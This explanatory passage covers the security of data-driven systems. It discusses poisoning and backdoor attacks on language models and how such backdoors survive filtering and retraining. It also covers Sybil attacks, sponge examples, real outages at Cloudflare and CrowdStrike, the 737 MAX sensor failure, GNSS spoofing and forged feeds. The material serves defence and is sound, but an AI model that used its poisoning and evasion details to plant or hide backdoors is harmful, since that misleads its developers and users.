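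The poisoned documents also have to be selected for training. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a dataset, which automated posting could manage. But the comments in Graf and colleagues' test averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. It is unclear whether such short texts would work. Graf and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite web pages before training removed the gibberish attack, although about two-thirds of planted claims about companies survived in substance.

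The October 2025 result therefore shows that a backdoor does not always need a fixed share of the data. It does not establish how many documents a useful attack on a leading model would need. Neither Hu's team nor Graf's repeated the original experiment.

### Systems that keep learning from users

Someone who poisons web data may wait months for the next model to be trained. Spam filters and recommendation systems update much more often, using what people click, rate or report. Their users produce part of the training data every day, and an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one.

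Suppose a mail service blocks a link when more than 80 per cent of users' verdicts on messages containing it are "spam". Of 1,000 people who judge a spammer's message, 900 report it, so the filter blocks the link. The spammer then opens 500 accounts, sends the message to all of them and clicks "not spam" in each. Now only 900 of 1,500 verdicts, or 60 per cent, are "spam", and the filter lets the link through for everyone. The same 500 accounts could get a competitor's newsletter blocked by reporting it.

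As with paid reviews, the records are genuine but inaccurate, because the filter counts 500 clicks by one person as the opinions of 500 people. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Making accounts harder to open, or giving new ones less weight, makes the attack harder, but honest new users then also have less influence.

An attacker needs fewer false examples to influence a model trained only on the past week's feedback than one trained on a year's, because the model learns from fewer examples overall. But the effect also disappears sooner after the attacker stops.

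In federated learning, participants have even more influence. Each phone or organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its proposed changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the data, so it cannot inspect it for poison. It can, however, limit the effect of extreme proposals, for example by taking the median instead of the average. If four honest participants propose changes of 4, 5, 5 and 6 to a weight and an attacker proposes 100, the average is 24 but the median is 5.

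Ignoring outliers works best when honest participants resemble each other. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, warn that honest proposals can look like outliers when people's data differ greatly. The rule may then discard an unusual but honest user's contribution, while an attacker can hide within the normal spread. The median also fails once the attacker controls more than half the participants, which false identities make easier.

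### Defences for training data

#### Hashes and delays

A hash of each picture stops split-view poisoning if the dataset's maker computed it before the attacker took over the domain and the user's software checks it. It does not help if the picture was already harmful when the hash was computed. Two older face datasets included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six popular download programs they examined for each dataset checked them.

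Checking images against their original hashes also rejects those with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A user who insisted on exact matches would have lost 62 per cent of the available images. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass that check.

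For snapshots, changing the timing gives better protection. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of them from a badly timed or random edit, given that volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. This would remove 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute wait. Neither method would catch an edit that looks correct to a human reader, and both would work less well on articles that few people watch.

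#### Source records

A source record gives each example's origin and collection date. With such records, developers can exclude anonymous text or give it less weight. They can also remove everything from a source that later proves hostile, although they may then have to retrain the model. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources for this reason. But attackers can plant comments on someone else's genuine website, and a record that names only the site will make a planted comment look as trustworthy as the article above it.

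#### Filtering

The filters in Graf and colleagues' test removed 94.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8 per cent of the same kind of pages with their natural comments left in place. They were rejecting low-quality pages in general and were only slightly more likely to remove a poisoned one. An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter removes 99 per cent, the attacker needs to submit 25,000.

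Filters that look for suspicious formats may also miss the most effective poison. Hu and colleagues tried documents that imitated conversations between a user and an agent, which a filter could recognise by their layout. With the company name as trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 3.2 per cent for these documents and 92.7 per cent for the ordinary-looking ones.

Testing a suspicious batch by training a small model on it can also miss a backdoor. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned lists would have passed the test. To find the backdoor, an auditor would have had to train a model on a mix of those lists and clean ones of the same kind.

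#### Robust training

Robust training limits the harm from poison that remains in the data. One method caps the influence of any single example. Halder and colleagues analysed theoretically how the cap, τ, affects error. Raising the cap preserves more true information from rare, extreme examples, so the error from discarding that information shrinks roughly as τ⁻ᵝ, but it also gives poisoned examples more influence, which adds an error of about ε × τᵞ. The positive numbers β and γ depend on the data.

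With the cap that best balances the two errors, the remaining damage grows as ε to the power 2β/(β + γ). If β and γ are both 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth. In a simpler case without extreme examples, the damage grows as ε², so the same cut would reduce it to a hundredth. Removing poison therefore helps less when a model has to learn from rare, extreme cases. These calculations concern general damage and do not show that a cap would stop a backdoor.

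Developers can also look for a backdoor after training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list methods that use a small set of clean examples to detect a poisoned model or train the bad behaviour out of it. Ordinary training on clean data may not remove a backdoor, since three stages of it left Hu and colleagues' strongest one almost unchanged. Tests of ability would not have revealed that backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

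## How accurate, fresh and available input data must be

A model trained on clean data and running on a secure server can still produce wrong decisions if the data it receives in use is wrong, late or missing. The worst failures described here were accidents, but each one shows what an attacker could do on purpose.

### Four requirements

Input data must meet four separate requirements: it must be accurate, available in time, fresh (measured or recorded recently) and complete (containing every record it should, exactly once).

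Data can meet three of these requirements and fail the fourth. A thermometer reading from last night may have been accurate then but be out of date now. A list of a card's payments may be correct and up to date in every line but lack the payments that matter.

A useful requirement for input data specifies how wrong or how old an input can be before the output changes. "As accurate as possible" is not a useful requirement, because accuracy costs money and most decisions do not need much of it.

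Suppose the bank declines any payment above a card's limit of €1,000, and converts foreign payments with a feed of exchange rates. A customer spends $1,080 when the feed puts the dollar at €0.92, so the payment comes to €993.60 and the bank approves it. The answer would change if the true rate were above 1,000/1,080, or €0.9259, which is 0.64 per cent higher. This is the margin, m. Two things use it up: the error in the rate when the supplier recorded it, e, and the movement of the market since then, which is at most the hourly change r times the age of the rate in hours, t. For small percentages the decision is safe as long as

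e + r × t < m.

If the supplier's rates are accurate to 0.14 per cent, 0.50 per cent of the permitted error remains for ageing. In a quiet market that moves by at most 0.1 per cent an hour, a rate can be nearly five hours old. In a crisis, when the market moves by 1 per cent an hour, it must be less than 30 minutes old.

The margin also varies from payment to payment. For a purchase of $500, or €460, the rate could double without changing the answer. For one of $1,086, or €999.12, the margin is 0.09 per cent, less than the supplier's own error, so even a new rate could give the wrong answer. The bank has to decide how many such mistakes it will accept.

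Completeness works similarly. If a tree in the fraud model tests whether a card has made more than five payments in the past hour, and a thief has made six, one lost record changes the result. If he has made twelve, it takes seven lost records. A missing count also needs its own marker in the data, because if the pipeline records it as 0, a heavily used stolen card looks unused.

No simple formula covers a model with 87 features, but the bank can rerun the model on a day's past payments with one input delayed or altered, and count the decisions that change. If a ten-minute delay in the payment counts changed 0.01 per cent of 4.2 million daily decisions, 420 decisions a day would be affected. This figure is a fair guide to the effect of accidents, which affect payments at random, but not of attacks, because a thief who knows that the payment counts are ten minutes late will make all his purchases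 within ten minutes.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppliers usually state availability as a percentage of the year. A feed that works 99.9 per cent of the time fails for 0.1 per cent of 8,760 hours, or just under nine hours a year. If a system needs ten such feeds, and they fail independently of each other, the chance that all ten work at a given moment is

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990, or 99.0 per cent.

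The system then lacks at least one feed for about 87 hours a year. To raise the whole system's availability to 99.9 per cent, the bank would need each feed to be available 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows 53 minutes of failure per feed a year.

Feeds often share a supplier, network or data centre, and then they do not fail independently. If all ten always failed together, the total would be only nine hours, but the model would have no outside data during that time.

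Reducing the number of feeds a model needs is often cheaper than improving them. If the model can score payments acceptably without seven of the ten feeds, only failures in the other three matter, and these add up to about 26 hours. Allowing older data also helps. If an exchange rate is good for five hours, the bank can store the last one, and a two-hour interruption does no harm.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

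Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. The company estimates that about 20 per cent of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 18 November 2025, much of this network failed because of a file that Cloudflare itself had produced. Its chief executive published an account of the failure the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

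A Cloudflare product uses a model to score every request for a web page so that websites can block bots (automated visitors). The model reads a file that lists its features. This file had to be current because bot operators change their methods quickly, so a database query rebuilt it every five minutes and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database, which let users see the descriptions of underlying tables they could already access indirectly. The query that built the file requested a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned the matching columns from the underlying database, so the file contained many duplicate features.

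The program that routes traffic sets aside memory in advance for up to 200 of the model's features. About 60 were in use before the change, and the new file held more than 200. Prince writes that the change more than doubled the number of rows, but he does not explain how the number of features rose that far.

Cloudflare was moving its customers between two versions of this program. In the newer one, the code that checked the limit reported an error that nothing handled, so the program crashed and visitors to those customers' websites got an error page. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many real people, while those that didn't use the scores were unaffected. The false zeros were harder to notice than the crash because a rule that blocks every score below a certain figure treats a missing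 score recorded as zero like any other low score.

The engineers took a long time to find the cause. Cloudflare was changing permissions on one part of the database at a time, so every five minutes the query might produce a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought someone was targeting both. Errors reached customers' traffic by 11:28. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the production of new files, and by 14:30 they had restored an earlier version. The last services recovered at 17:06.

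Prince states that no attack or malicious activity caused the outage, directly or indirectly. The usual security checks on data would not have prevented it, because the file came from the right source, nobody had tampered with it on the way, and it was a few minutes old. If Cloudflare had signed the file, the signature would have been valid.

The program's developers had assumed that a file from their own colleagues would always be well formed. Prince's remedies include checking Cloudflare's own generated files as strictly as data from users. This is sensible even if an organisation trusts all its staff, since the engineers who changed the permissions had no reason to think about bots. It also limits what an intruder can do, because anyone able to add about 140 rows to that file could have caused the same outage deliberately.

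The mistake did more damage because it spread so quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and could reverse a release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes, including this file, skipped the stages and reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the repair programme was complete. Most configuration changes now go out in stages too, and Cloudflare expects that the November file would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. Files released in stages are somewhat less fresh when they arrive, because they wait for a health check at each stage.

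### A check with the same mistake in it

Cloudflare's file went through no check that could safely reject it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike did check a faulty file before sending it out, but the file passed.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs inside the core of the operating system, so a serious error there crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly updates the sensor with files of new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) correctly describes these files as configuration data and not code, but one of them still crashed customers' machines.

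In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. This caused no problems for five months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never read that field. The 12 automated test cases also used wildcards there. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its 20-entry list, and Windows crashed.

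The Content Validator, the program that checked the file, compared it with the same description of the sensor that the pattern's writers had used, which specified 21 inputs. Loading the file into a real sensor and using the new pattern would have exposed the fault at once. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern this way and releases patterns in stages. It has also added a check inside the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the list. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were online again.

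### One angle sensor

The data that led to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft was false, even though it arrived on time and in the correct format.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Before Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, mechanics had replaced the left sensor with one that a repair shop had most likely calibrated wrongly. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that it read 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. Because of this false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this with a switch on the controls, MCAS could push again five seconds after they released the switch.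 They lost control of the aircraft. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure.

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle display, and Lion Air had not. KNKT concluded that the missing warning made the fault harder for the pilots and mechanics to diagnose.

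Aviation rules set the required reliability of an input according to the consequences of a wrong one. The permitted probability is one in 100,000 for a failure that engineers class as "major" and one in ten million for a "hazardous" one. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, or a million hours of sensor use, with one failure. A rate of one in a million meets the limit for "major" but is ten times too high for "hazardous", though a single failure is weak evidence for a rate. The wider 737 fleet had a better record, with 25 false stall warnings, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in ten million, roughly at the limit for "hazardous".

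Boeing's choice of a single sensor depended on how it classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight. It classed the failure as "major" because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within about three seconds. KNKT judged that the failure was hazardous and that Boeing should therefore have avoided relying on one sensor.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* gives the tolerance as 5.5 degrees. If the readings disagree, the system that includes MCAS switches itself off, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*.

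### What to do when the data fails

Switching off was a good fallback for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but few systems are so easy to do without. The bank's fraud model has five obvious fallbacks when it can't score a payment, and the best one for an accidental failure may be the worst against an attacker who can cause the failure at will.

| Fallback | What happens to payments | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
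|---|---|---|
| Stop | The bank sends no answer | Whatever the shop's terminal or the card network does by default |
| Allow | All go through | Free use of stolen cards |
| Deny | None go through | A means of sabotage or extortion |
| Last good data | The model scores them using old records | Purchases that do not count as recent activity |
| Hand over to a person | They wait for an analyst | A queue that hides his own payments |

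If payments arrive at an even rate, the bank receives 175,000 an hour. About 140 of these are frauds, and the model normally stops about 116 of them. After an accident, allowing every payment for an hour is clearly better than denying them all. It lets through about 116 more frauds than usual and customers notice nothing, whereas denying every payment turns away nearly 175,000 honest ones.

But the figure of 116 applies only if thieves do not know about the failure. A gang that can cause it would save up thousands of stolen cards and use them all in the same hour. The bank can limit the loss by allowing only small payments, say three per card of up to £50 each. A gang with 1,000 cards could then take at most £150,000. The limits have to run on a separate system that the gang cannot disable in the same way.

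Stopping doesn't fully settle what happens, because another program is waiting for the answer and will act when none comes. If the card network approves small payments after a timeout, then the bank's system allows those payments by stopping, perhaps without anyone at the bank having chosen that outcome.

Falling back on the last good data suits inputs that change slowly. The fraud model's trees are hardly worse today than they were yesterday, and Cloudflare's network recovered once it had an older feature file. It doesn't suit the count of a card's payments over the past hour, because if an attacker freezes that feed, his fifteenth purchase gets the same count as his first. The bank should set a maximum age for each input and use another fallback once the data is older than that.

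Cloudflare now combines several of these options. Its systems first fall back to the last configuration known to work. If they can't, each product either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through because it considers this much better than downtime. For a login system, blocking is usually the right choice. During the November outage, most new logins to Cloudflare's Access product failed. Those failures kept legitimate users out of the applications behind Access, but would also have kept out anyone using a stolen password.

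Some Cloudflare customers made their own fallback during the outage by routing visitors around its network. Hicks, in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, observed that this restored their websites but often made them slower, and that other customers preferred to wait. Customers who bypassed the network also lost Cloudflare's filtering. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that criminals could have seen the change in a website's public address records and launched attacks that Cloudflare would have blocked. He cited no measured harm but warned that these companies should examine their logs.

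Handing every payment over to a person would require far more analysts than the bank normally needs. If an analyst needs three minutes for each payment, reviewing 175,000 an hour would take 8,750 analysts on duty. The bank normally needs about eight, to review the roughly 164 alarms that the model raises each hour. The bank could send people only the largest payments, but an attacker could then fill that queue too.

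People also need time to understand what has gone wrong. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. Even with an extra pilot in the cockpit, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The crew of Flight 610 pulled back on the controls within seconds, as Boeing had expected, but never identified the cause. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the redesign, rightly required that after any foreseeable failure of the system that moves the tail's stabiliser, a safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

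Fallback code also rarely runs, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed for years. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used an emergency switch to turn off an internal testing tool. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule, and it triggered an old bug that made about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic fail for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The only way to know that a fallback works is to test it by deliberately causing the failure on a small scale.

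### Deliberate overload

An attacker can trigger a fallback without breaking in, by jamming a feed that arrives by radio or by sending a system more work than it can do. The usual way to overload a system is to flood it with requests from many computers. An attacker needs fewer resources if he can find requests that are easy to send but take the system a lot of work to answer.

Some models give attackers little opportunity to increase the computation an input requires. The bank's fraud model runs at most six tests in each of 250 trees, so no payment can require more than 1,500 tests. A language model's computation depends on the number of tokens. A common word may be a single token, while an unusual string of the same length can be many. The model also repeats most of its computation for every token it writes, so a short request that produces a long answer requires a lot of computation.

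In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) searched for the inputs that take a model the most time or energy to process. They started with random inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, and repeatedly combined and altered those that took the most. The most effective inputs raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200, with the largest effects on language models. In a test on Microsoft's online translation service, response time rose from about a millisecond to about six seconds. These results come from particular models of that time, and operators now commonly limit the length of inputs and answers.

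A few such requests can greatly reduce a server's capacity. Suppose a server takes 10 milliseconds for each request and so handles 100 a second. If one request in 20 takes a full second, the average rises to 59.5 milliseconds and the capacity falls to about 17 a second. The bank receives about 49 payments a second on average. If this server scored them, more than half would miss the 200-millisecond deadline.

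Failures can also create extra work. During the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging systems added details to every error, which used so much processing power that pages that still worked became slower. After the repair, waiting customers all tried to log in to the control panel, many of them repeatedly, and the backlog of login attempts overloaded it from 14:40 to 15:30. An attacker can exploit these effects by sending requests that cause errors which take a lot of processing power to handle, or by interrupting a service briefly so that its users overload it when they return.

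The basic defence is to limit each request's time, memory or length and to give each user a quota. The system must also handle requests that reach the limit without crashing. Cloudflare set a maximum of 200 features to prevent excessive memory use, but its program crashed when it received more than that, which brought the network down.

### Automatic validation

Data validation means checking data against written rules before using it. For a card payment, a program can check the format (the amount is a number and the currency code exists), the range (the amount is above zero), the time (the record is less than a minute old) and uniqueness (no other record has the same number). It can also check a whole batch, for example by comparing today's average payment and share of empty fields with last week's.

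Such rules are good at catching accidents, because accidental errors are not disguised as normal data. A rule that every feature name must be unique would have rejected Cloudflare's file in November, as would a rule that the number of features may not change by more than a fifth in five minutes. The company's engineering rules now require every service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state before processing anything. The check belongs in the program that reads the data, because the program that writes it may share the mistake, as CrowdStrike's did. A program that rejects a file then needs a safe fallback, or an attacker can send malformed data just to trigger the rejection.

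A plausible lie is much harder to catch, because a rule describes what data could look like and a liar can choose any value that fits. If a dishonest shop sells jewellery but reports itself as a grocer, it sends a valid code that thousands of genuine grocers also send every day. To find the lie, the bank needs to know something about the shop that is not in the record.

Batch statistics do little to detect a small number of false records. Twenty false records among 4.2 million are 0.0005 per cent of the day's data and do not noticeably change any average that anyone monitors. Limits on sudden change do not stop a patient attacker either. If the bank accepts a rise of up to 10 per cent a day in a shop's normal turnover, an attacker who adds 5 per cent a day can nearly double it in two weeks without triggering a rejection.

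Stricter rules for checking input data let through less false data but also reject more genuine data. Many honest customers spend twice their usual amount in the week before Christmas, and a rule strict enough to stop a patient attacker would stop them too. A bank can estimate the number of false alarms from past data. It can't estimate the amount of false data it missed in the same way, because false data that passed every check is recorded as genuine.

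## Falsifying a live feed: why a genuine source can deliver false data

The jeweller who poses as a grocer could put a valid signature on his false code, and the bank would then know exactly which shop had sent it. The usual argument for relying on a secured data feed overlooks this possibility:

1. The message comes from the source that it names.
2. The source reports what it observed.
3. What the source observed reflects the part of the world that the data should describe.
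4. Therefore the data is accurate.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, apart from ordinary measurement error. But a signature supports only authenticity, the premise about the sender. Accuracy also depends on the other two premises, which no cryptographic check can test.

### Forged and blocked satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the time radio signals take to reach it. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of sending. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. An error of a millionth of a second in one travel time changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

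EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page by the agency that runs services for the EU's satellite system, Galileo, distinguishes two kinds of interference. Jamming floods the satellites' frequencies with other signals, so the receiver can't pick out the real ones. Spoofing sends fake satellite signals, from which the receiver calculates a false position or time. A pilot can usually see that the position is missing when signals are jammed, but the instruments may look normal during spoofing, even though the signals don't come from the sender the receiver assumes.

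*GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that spoofing is possible because the formats of civilian satellite navigation signals are public and traditionally included no proof of origin. Someone who records the signals at one place and rebroadcasts them makes a receiver calculate the location where they were recorded. To make the receiver calculate some other location, an attacker has to shift the timing of each satellite's signal by a different amount. Delaying them all equally changes the calculated time but not the position, because the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock. A wrong time can still do harm, since power grids and financial systems rely on satellite time.

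Official counts of GPS interference often do not separate jamming from spoofing. Latvia's air navigation company recorded 26 cases of interference in 2022, 1,276 in 2025 and 848 in the first ten months of 2026, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). The 2026 figure was 27.7 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025. The company thinks the rise since 2022 is most likely connected with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

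Wider totals are hard to compare. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites 36,253 interference events that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded between January 2023 and September 2024, and a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The one-month estimate is higher than the 21-month total, so either the two count different things or one of them is badly wrong.

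Counts of affected aircraft can differ even for a single event. On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference disrupted GPS over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites one tracking website's count of around 50 affected aircraft. UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports a higher count that also covers parts of neighbouring countries. Seven aircraft approaching Schiphol airport had problems but landed safely. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely. Two analyses of tracking data pointed to a possible transmitter in the North Sea, but nobody has established who or what caused the interference.

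Ships rely on the same signals. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the ship-tracking company Windward counted interference with nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf. Ships broadcast their own positions to avoid collisions. If someone spoofs a ship's receiver, the ship's transmitter broadcasts the false position, and a port or insurer receives it in an authentic message from the right ship.

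### What Galileo's authentication covers

Galileo declared its authentication service, OSNMA, operational on 24 July 2025. It lets a receiver check that the orbit and clock data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered them. Wang and colleagues describe the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. A satellite broadcasts the data. Galileo also broadcasts a short tag, computed from the data and a key that is still secret.
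2. The receiver stores both.
3. Galileo later broadcasts the key. The receiver checks it against a chain of keys that leads back to one with Galileo's signature.
4. The receiver computes the tag itself and compares it with the stored one.

Once Galileo releases the key, an attacker can compute valid tags too. That should be too late, because the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the release. To check this, the receiver needs an approximate time from another source. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*, this must be a trusted clock accurate to within five minutes when the process starts. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes three attacks that target this dependence on time. Researchers tried them on two commercial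 and two software-based receivers, all with OSNMA.

A larger gap is that OSNMA authenticates the contents of the message but not its travel time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. An attacker can keep the genuine data and its valid tag and change only when the signal seems to arrive. Shifting one satellite's signal by a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres without invalidating any tag.

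Galileo is developing a second service, the Signal Authentication Service, to close this gap. It encrypts the rapid code that receivers use to measure distance on another Galileo frequency. A receiver downloads short pieces of that code in advance, in a form it can't yet read, and records the satellite signal at the times when those pieces are due to be broadcast. When Galileo releases the OSNMA key, the receiver unlocks the pieces and looks for them in its recording. An attacker who did not know the code beforehand could not have generated it.

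| Interference | Does OSNMA reveal it? | What the second service should add |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No, though the receiver loses its signal | Nothing |
| Invented orbit or clock data | Yes | A check on the signal as well |
| Genuine data with false timing | Not by itself | A check on the signal used to measure distance |

OSNMA does not yet authenticate GPS data, although EUSPA plans to add this, and it helps only people whose receivers support it. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times, so the attacker may be the driver, who has the receiver in his own cab. Aviation is further behind, as the standards for aircraft receivers were only beginning to include OSNMA in July 2025. The interference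 over Latvia and the Netherlands therefore mostly reached aircraft without it.

### The Associated Press account

At 1:07:50 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. There had been no explosions. Someone had broken into the account, and the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The false report briefly cut the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by $136.5 billion, according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*. The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* reports that another index, the Dow Jones, fell by 1 per cent and was back at its earlier level four minutes later.

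Which premise failed depends on what counts as the source. The message did not come from the AP as an organisation, but it did come from the AP's account, and Twitter could confirm only the account. A program that read the account's posts therefore received authentic data by the only test available to it, even though no AP journalist had observed what the message reported.

One of two views about who sold first is that trading programs read the message and sold shares before people could react. This was technically possible. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services that scored the words in news articles as good or bad for a company or the market, and a software firm that had let trading companies feed tweets into their programs since 2009. A sentence about explosions, the White House and an injured president would have scored very badly.

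The other view is that people sold first and the programs followed. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found that the first high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not react until 15 seconds after the message. A program reading the message directly would normally have reacted within milliseconds. Hunsader thinks that programs that follow the market joined in once prices fell, and that 20 per cent of trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Richard Brown, who ran the automated news service at Thomson Reuters, also thought a human response was the likely cause, and that electronic trading sped up both the fall and the recovery.

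Brown's company sold news to trading programs, so he had a reason to defend them. Hunsader, who compared the programs to lemmings, had no such reason, so his view is more persuasive. His figure of 15 seconds is still not proof, because a program could have waited for other accounts to repeat the story. Trading firms keep their programs secret, and *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* concludes that this secrecy and the speed of events make causes hard to establish.

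If Hunsader is right, many of the programs that sold were reacting to share prices rather than to the false message. Those prices were authentic and accurately recorded real trades. The same is true when a trader manipulates a price by buying or selling. A program that checked only where its price data came from would have found nothing wrong.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

On 7 April 2025 a false headline moved share prices much further than the AP message had, although nobody had hacked an account. The market was falling because of new US import tariffs. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether the president would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett said the president would decide.

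Shortly after 10 a.m., accounts on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China. One was Walter Bloomberg, a widely followed account with no connection to the Bloomberg news agency. The business channel CNBC showed the headline on air, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4 per cent earlier that morning, was soon up more than 3 per cent. The White House then called the story fake, and prices dropped again.

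Every message came from the account or company it named. CNBC and Reuters did not intend to deceive anyone, but they passed on a claim they had not confirmed, as CNBC later admitted. Their names made the claim look better supported than it was, since Reuters was relying on CNBC.

Stronger authentication could have helped in 2013. If the AP had signed its posts with a key kept off Twitter, a trading program could have rejected the unsigned message. The same check would have accepted the 2025 headline, because CNBC and Reuters really had published it.

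The headline is also hard to classify. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, but not for China. A developer who later labelled old headlines by whether the event occurred might mark this one as true, even though Hassett had not made the statement attributed to him.

### One car at the traffic lights

A genuine source can also send false data about itself. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies traffic lights that adjust their timing to messages from approaching cars. Each equipped car broadcasts its position and speed and signs the message with a valid certificate. But an owner who takes control of his car's transmitter can make it sign any position he likes, so the lights can receive a false position in an authentic message from a real car.

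The researchers examined I-SIG, a US government-sponsored system that engineers had tried on public roads. A computer at the junction estimates when each car will reach the stop line. Its control algorithm then compares possible sequences and lengths of green lights and chooses the plan with the lowest total delay.

As long as only some cars have transmitters, the computer also has to estimate how many others are waiting. It treats the farthest stationary car with a transmitter as the end of the queue and assumes that cars without transmitters fill the space in front. Suppose a lane is empty and the attacker reports a stationary car 245 metres from the stop line. If each car takes up seven metres, the computer assumes a queue of 35. If each needs two seconds to cross, the empty lane may get 70 seconds of green while drivers wait on the other roads. The attacker can repeat the report each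 time the lights change.

Giving every car a transmitter would remove this guesswork, but the researchers found a second weakness. The developers had limited the algorithm to planning two stages of lights ahead because the roadside computers were too slow to compute longer plans in time. The algorithm therefore tried to fit all reported cars into the next green light for their direction. A false report of one late arrival could keep that light green until the imaginary car had passed.

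Chen and colleagues tested the attacks in a commercial traffic simulator, using the settings of a real junction. In the worst case, one attacking car raised total delay by 68.1 per cent. Without an attack, I-SIG reduced delay by 26.6 per cent compared with ordinary lights. Multiplying the two effects gives

0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234,

so the attacked system caused 23.4 per cent more delay than the lights it was supposed to improve on. When the false reports blocked a whole approach to the junction, 22 per cent of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

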